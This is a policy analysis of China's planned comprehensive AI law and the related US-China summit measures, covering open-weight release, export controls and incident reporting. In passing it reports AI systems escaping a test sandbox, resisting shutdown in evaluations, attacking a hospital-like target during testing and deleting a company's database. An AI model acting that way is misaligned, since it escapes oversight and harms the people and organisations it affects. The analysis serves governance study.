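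In August K3 also got around one of the British institute's test sandboxes. Two months later, Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi model and limited its ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The timing suggests that Moonshot was responding to the tests, though it may have planned the change earlier. Limiting an open-weight model's abilities is probably safer than training it to refuse, because removing a refusal is easier for users than teaching the model a missing skill.

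The public evidence on Alibaba is weaker. In June the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a body founded by the Chinese state, reported that Alibaba and other members had safety processes from training to deployment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). But the committee was inspecting its own members, and a list of processes does not show how a model behaves. The British, American, Fangcun and Concordia tests did not cover Qwen4-Max. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the 17 Chinese companies that had endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments by early 2025.

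Companies' own results are a poor substitute for outside tests. According to DeepSeek's figures, the April version of V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. But CAISI, which chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, estimated that the model was about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

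CAISI's findings call for caution because it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, though it did reproduce one of DeepSeek's published results to check its set-up. Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports Alibaba's statement that Qwen4-Max outperforms Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, which needs the same caution because Alibaba is comparing its own model with competitors' models.

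### From data to monitoring

The division of the life cycle below is one plausible reading of Wang's plan, and everything in the last column is inference.

| Stage | What applies to the companies now | What the plan might add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Lawful sources and sample checks, for services open to the mainland public | Records of sources for every large model |
| Computing power | US controls on chips; no Chinese safety duty based on the size of a training run | A more secure supply; registration of very large training runs |
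| Training | Ethics review of some projects | Isolation, logs and limits on what a model in training can reach |
| Evaluation | Mainly content tests before a public launch | Tests for deception, resistance to shutdown and hacking, before internal use |
| Release | Filing for public services; registration of some technology exports | Safety tests before a company publishes weights |
| Deployment | Rules on labels, companions and users' data | Limits on agents' permissions; human approval of risky actions |
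| Monitoring | Reports of network incidents and product flaws | Reports of near misses and dangerous behaviour |

**Data.** Having to record data sources could be awkward for any developer that trained on the outputs of other companies' models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, alleges that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. The report comes from political opponents of Beijing, and Chinese regulators may not object to the practice. But a company would still have to decide what to write in a record that officials, and perhaps foreign courts, could later read. Alibaba would also need to show that it had not trained on data from its shoppers and cloud customers without a legal ground.

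**Computing power.** The most immediate limit is a US rule. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before the rule, Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them. If Moonshot loses this access entirely, it expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in *The Business Times* (2026).

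Moonshot would probably gain the most if the laws Wang promised on data and computing power gave developers better access to domestic data centres, because it has no chip or cloud business of its own. Alibaba has more alternatives. Its chief executive said in November that it is using chips from its subsidiary T-Head to train its next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). DeepSeek has cut its running costs by replacing V4 Pro with a model that has a third as many parameters.

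A lifecycle standard that covered research might require a developer to isolate a model during training and log what it does. Alibaba could collect those logs from its own cloud. A start-up that rents computing power would need the data centre's owner to cooperate, and a foreign owner might refuse to give records to a Chinese regulator.

**Evaluation.** DeepSeek would have the hardest timetable. It published one version of V4 Pro on 13 August, V4.1-Flash 28 days later and an update 37 days after that. If DeepSeek had to complete a three-week set of tests before each release, testing would take up more than half the time between versions. Concordia's own report illustrates the problem, as it came out more than ten weeks after DeepSeek began sending V4 Pro's users to another model. A workable standard could require the full tests for a new model and a shorter set for an update, with the full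 set repeated if the shorter one revealed new abilities.

The companies may help decide what those tests contain. In July, the MIIT-led institute that is building a safety benchmark invited companies to join the work, according to Chen. The benchmark is to include attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Developers know their models best, but they also have a reason to prefer tests their models can pass.

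China's own export controls now affect the **release** stage. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. DeepSeek had completed the registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites a social media account linked to CCTV.

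The draft does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API. Alibaba could therefore sell a French company access to Qwen4-Max from servers in China without an export licence. Installing the model in a data centre in Singapore might count as deploying it abroad. If it did, foreign data centres would be harder to use, because Washington would control the chips there under the American chip rule and Beijing would control the models.

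The immediate effect on open releases may be small. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) think people overreacted to the draft, since it promises automatic approval for open-source technology. They add that others worry about the precedent, because Beijing could later use the same procedure to hold back its AI companies. The procedure could also become a safety check. If an AI law required tests before a company published weights, officials could ask for the results at registration, when they could still stop the release.

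**Deployment.** The most important difference between the companies is who runs the agent. Moonshot's one-click service keeps agents working around the clock for customers, so duties to limit permissions or ask for human approval would fall directly on Moonshot. A company that builds its own agent on DeepSeek's API decides what the agent can reach, so a sensible rule would make that company responsible for it. Alibaba both develops Qwen and rents computing power to businesses that use it. As a cloud host, it can cut off a dangerous agent, but reading all its customers' work would create a privacy problem.

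Qwen4-Max runs on Alibaba's own service, so the company can look for attacks, warn users and repair the model for everyone at once. DeepSeek and Moonshot can do this only for customers of their own services. Any duty to monitor would therefore be easiest to enforce for Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed.

### When the weights are abroad

V4 Pro shows how quickly a developer can lose control of an open model. DeepSeek published the August version's weights on 13 August. Eleven days later, Nvidia made the model available worldwide on its own service, under its own terms. Three weeks after that, DeepSeek began to send its own users to another model. If someone had found a serious fault in October, DeepSeek could have published a warning and a corrected version, but Nvidia and everyone else with a copy would have decided whether to install it.

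That loss of control is permanent, as UK AISI notes, but it has benefits. Nobody can change or switch off a business's copy of the model unless the business consents, and safety researchers can study the weights directly.

| Duty | After someone downloads the model abroad |
|---|---|
| Keep records of data and training | Survives, because the developer holds the records |
| Test before release | Survives, because the developer finishes it before the download |
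| Publish test results and known flaws | Survives |
| Repair flaws | Survives in part; the developer can offer a new version but cannot replace old copies |
| Report incidents | Survives in part; the developer can report only what it learns |
| Check users and filter their requests | Lost, except on the developer's own service |
| Suspend or withdraw the model | Lost, except on the developer's own service |

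Chinese officials could punish DeepSeek for skipping a test, but they have no practical power over an American company that runs a copy of its model for American customers. They could fully enforce only the duties that the developer can carry out in China, mostly before release. Lifecycle standards for open models would therefore have to focus on the period before release, even though Wang presented them as covering every stage.

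The tests would also have to reflect how people use open weights. A user who downloads V4 Pro does not have to install any guardrails, so Concordia's figure of 40 per cent for resistance to shutdown is a better guide to the risk than 12 per cent. Testers should also try retraining the model to remove its refusals, as some users will.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory judges risk by the setting in which a model works, the source of the threat and the abilities that make harm possible. This method is harder to apply to open-weight models, because the developer can measure a model's abilities but cannot know who will use it or in what setting. The developer would have to assume fairly bad users and settings, which makes the standard stricter than for a closed model with the same abilities.

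According to 凤凰网, Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded over 600 million times, and developers have made more than 170,000 modified versions of them. Alibaba could not test or monitor all of those versions. A fair rule would hold Alibaba responsible for the original models and each developer responsible for their own changes, but many of these developers are individuals outside China whom Chinese regulators could not reach.

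Strict duties at release could also discourage companies from releasing open models. Alibaba has already closed its flagship model, presumably to earn more from it, and the cost of testing could lead DeepSeek or Moonshot to do the same. Regulators would find closed models easier to supervise. But defenders would lose tools such as the open model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, and China would lose some of its influence with foreign developers.

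### Burden or benefit

Those who expect the plan to burden companies point to existing rules. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a *New York Times* article, describes these rules as an added constraint on companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek racing to build stronger models, but identifies access to chips as the industry's dominant concern. Enforcement may tighten before any new law is passed. MLex's *Beijing signals tougher AI, cybersecurity enforcement as amended law nears* (2025) reports that a senior internet official promised closer oversight of AI under the amended Cybersecurity Law, and Legal 500 reports that the authorities have shifted their attention from writing rules to active supervision.

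New duties would be harder for some of the three companies to afford than for others. Testing and record-keeping cost roughly the same for each model, however much it earns. DeepSeek charges as little as $0.15 for a million tokens of new input at off-peak times, a tenth of Alibaba's price for Qwen4-Max, so it has less revenue per request to cover these costs. Alibaba can also spread them over a large cloud business. A law that applied the same procedure to every developer would therefore favour Alibaba, even if lawmakers did not intend it to.

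Wang's plan could benefit these companies by making compliance cheaper, mainly through transition periods and mutual recognition between agencies. Mutual recognition could save Moonshot a lot of duplicate work, because it has a chatbot, a coding tool and an agent service. Sandboxes would help less, because these companies mainly sell general-purpose models. Clear standards could also protect a careful developer in court, because judges now have few detailed rules for deciding whether a developer could have prevented harm.

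The companies also have political support. In July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for their open models and, in the same remarks, promised a faster AI law, according to Securities Times. He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Carnegie Endowment traces the leadership's new confidence in Chinese AI to the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025. An agency that treats these companies as national successes is unlikely to want rules that severely damage them, though it could still accept rules that delay a particular release.

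Some supporters also expect safety standards to win the trust of foreign customers. That could work in countries with no firm position on Chinese AI. It would probably achieve little in Washington, where the Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek as a supplier to federal civilian agencies. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, and objects to their links with the Chinese state. A Chinese safety certificate would not address either objection, but published tests that foreign laboratories could repeat would at least help with the first.

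The press accounts of Wang's announcement carried no reaction from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. Their actions, which are a better guide to their preferences, have been mixed. DeepSeek paid for an outside test that produced unflattering results, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability. But both companies still published their models' weights, and after that neither could enforce a lifecycle rule on the copies.

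## The month after the announcement

The NPC Standing Committee was already meeting when Wang Ruomeng spoke on 3 November. It considered no AI bill that week but ratified a treaty on AI. Later in the month, the Chinese and American presidents discussed AI safety in Shenzhen.

### The legislature's November session

The session ran from 2 to 6 November. The committee's leaders had proposed the agenda at a meeting on 22 October, 12 days before Wang's press conference. Xinhua's report of that meeting lists ten bills or packages of amendments, on subjects from finance to the Antarctic. The State Council, whose plan for 2026 promises AI legislation, sent two of them: a revision of the tax collection law and amendments to 15 other laws. The only item about AI was the State Council's request to ratify an agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.

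The committee passed five of the ten bills. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists new laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors, and Antarctic activities, along with a revised Water Law and the amendments to the 15 laws. The other five cover state-owned assets, finance, criminal procedure, renewable energy and tax collection. If they return at the next regular session, in late December, members would have to divide their time between them and any AI bill. The November agenda came out 11 days before the session. If the December agenda comes out similarly early, it would show by about the middle of the month whether an AI bill was ready for its first reading.

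One of the 15 amended laws was the Emergency Response Law. Three days earlier, Wang had called for joint emergency response to AI incidents, but the amendment is unrelated. It changes one phrase in Article 29, so that it refers to government departments at the provincial level and above instead of the county level and above. Most of the other amendments also concern which governments write plans, such as those for forests, islands or workers' health. Several replace references to older environmental statutes with references to the new environmental code. None of the 15 amendments mentions AI.

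A serious AI accident would probably still count as an emergency under the law's general rules. But the amendment does not specify whom an AI company should contact, or give any agency the power to order a company to shut down a model.

On 6 November the committee also removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. Xinhua reported the removal without giving a reason or naming a successor. Any new system for reporting flaws in AI would need his ministry, MIIT, to cooperate. A change of minister could delay the system, though civil servants would do most of the drafting.

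### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The one-sentence ratification decision approves the agreement that a representative of the Chinese government signed in Shanghai on 16 July. The committee's leaders had reviewed a draft two days before the vote, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026).

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed it on the first day, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant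 Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members.

China was the first to ratify. At a press briefing on 9 November, reported by the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called this a sign of China's sincerity as initiator and host. He said China would work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity building for Global South countries. A commentary in Economic Daily (经济日报) on 15 November put more emphasis on the speed, contrasting the ratification, less than four months after the founding, with a fragmented system of global governance in which developing countries have too little say.

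The speed is less surprising than the commentary suggests, because China proposed the organisation and the treaty places no obvious burden on it. Ratification is a commitment by the Chinese state to the other members. It gives Chinese AI companies no new duties at home and does not replace the comprehensive law that Wang promised.

The organisation could still help with the international half of his plan, including vulnerability notices and emergency response, but its stated aims are very general. Members are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary of the agreement mentions no duty to tell other members about a dangerous flaw.

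Guo's priorities also point towards more urgent work than training. A hospital needs a warning the same day if criminals are already exploiting a flaw in its AI agent, whereas a health ministry can wait three months for a course on using AI. To issue such warnings, the organisation would need staff on call, an agreed scale of severity, and rules about who may see the details before the flaw is fixed. It would also need information from the United States, since most of the widely reported incidents of 2026 involved American companies.

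### From the September agreement to Shenzhen

China had a separate arrangement with the United States. Trump and Xi met in September and reached eight points of agreement, according to 凤凰网. They agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This could confuse the people who run the channel, because researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than humans. Officials in Beijing and Washington would have to agree whether to report incidents such as a coding agent deleting a company's database, or only those such as a much more powerful model escaping its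 developer's control.

By late October, the two governments were discussing whether AI cooperation could be one result of the next summit, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Wang called for international cooperation during these preparations, 16 days before the leaders met. He addressed the call to countries in general, but American officials were an obvious audience.

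*Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) described Trump arriving at the summit amid a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia, new American restrictions on chips and a series of technology outages in the United States. Xi promoted cooperation on AI on the eve of the meeting.

Xi and Trump met on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Xi wanted both countries to address the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to the same article and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The tone was warm, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,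 reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could describe an officer who studies each target for an hour, or one who approves 50 targets in a minute because the software recommended them.

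BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and its summary does not specify the guardrails. The phrase may refer to the military principle Bessent described, the September arrangements, or something the two governments had yet to work out.

| Measure | Date | Status |
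|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue on AI risks and benefits | September | Agreed; next round planned for November |
| US-China channel for AI incidents | September | Agreed in principle, to be set up |
| Joint vulnerability notices and emergency response | 3 November | Proposed by Wang |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 6 November | Ratified by China |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | 19 November | Reported by BigGo Finance, without details |
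| Human involvement in military decisions | 20 November | Agreed, according to Bessent |

### What the incident channel could do for Wang's plan

The incident channel is the closest of these measures to what Wang proposed. Suppose an agent that an American company is testing breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers through a flaw in database software that both countries use. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing which agent was responsible and when the intrusion began, so that the hospital could look for the damage in the right place.

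Wang's proposal would also require both governments to issue vulnerability notices, warning other organisations that use the same software, and to respond jointly to emergencies. In a joint response, American officials might get the company to stop the agent and preserve its logs while Chinese officials isolated the hospital's server. The September agreement, as 凤凰网 describes it, covers communication about incidents but neither of these steps.

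China's 2021 ban on sharing undisclosed flaws abroad means the two governments would normally have to exchange the details themselves. Each might withhold some details because its own intelligence services wanted to use the flaw or because it feared the other side's would.

Trump's rejection of global regulation is a bigger problem for other parts of Wang's offer. Wang also wanted countries to align their regulatory frameworks and develop safety standards together, and the United States is very unlikely to agree to that under Trump. The two countries can warn each other about a runaway agent without having the same laws, so the narrow, practical items on Wang's list have the best prospects in Washington.

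The military principle concerns systems that armed forces choose to use, so it does not cover incidents like the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in a company's test. A country could keep a person in charge of every military strike and still have a laboratory lose control of an experiment.

### How commentators judged the plan

凤凰网 called the planned system one of the most comprehensive in the world and a model for combining development with safety, although its provisions had not been published. 财新网 was more reserved, and noted directly under its headline that China had no dedicated national AI law. 财新网's approach is more useful to a company lawyer, who has to advise on rules that exist.

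At a forum on cyberspace in Wuzhen that week, experts said that countries should strengthen their legal frameworks because AI was spreading quickly and creating ethical and security risks, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). Their view supports the direction of Wang's plan but does not help to choose between one general statute and a series of narrow ones.

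Chinese jurists already disagreed about that choice before the announcement. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) presented the views of Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin in English. Zhi prefers narrow laws and could welcome those Wang's plan promises on data, computing power and particular uses of AI. Dai's idea of a framework that assigns decisions to the right bodies fits Wang's description of the general law as the main structure of a building. But Zhi also wanted legislators to wait until they understood the technology better, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to speed up legislation.

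American specialists were more concerned with the summit. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations discussion between Kyle Chan, Henrietta Levin and Sarah Beran, mainly covered AI safety and trade. Chris McGuire's doubts about Beijing's international commitments apply more to Wang's offer of cooperation than to the planned law, which Chinese regulators could enforce even if other countries didn't trust Beijing.

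The incident channel would give both governments an easy way to test such doubts. American officials will sometimes learn of a Chinese incident from a victim or a security company before Beijing mentions it, and the reverse will also happen. If the official report then arrives promptly and matches what they already know, they will have some reason to believe the next report.
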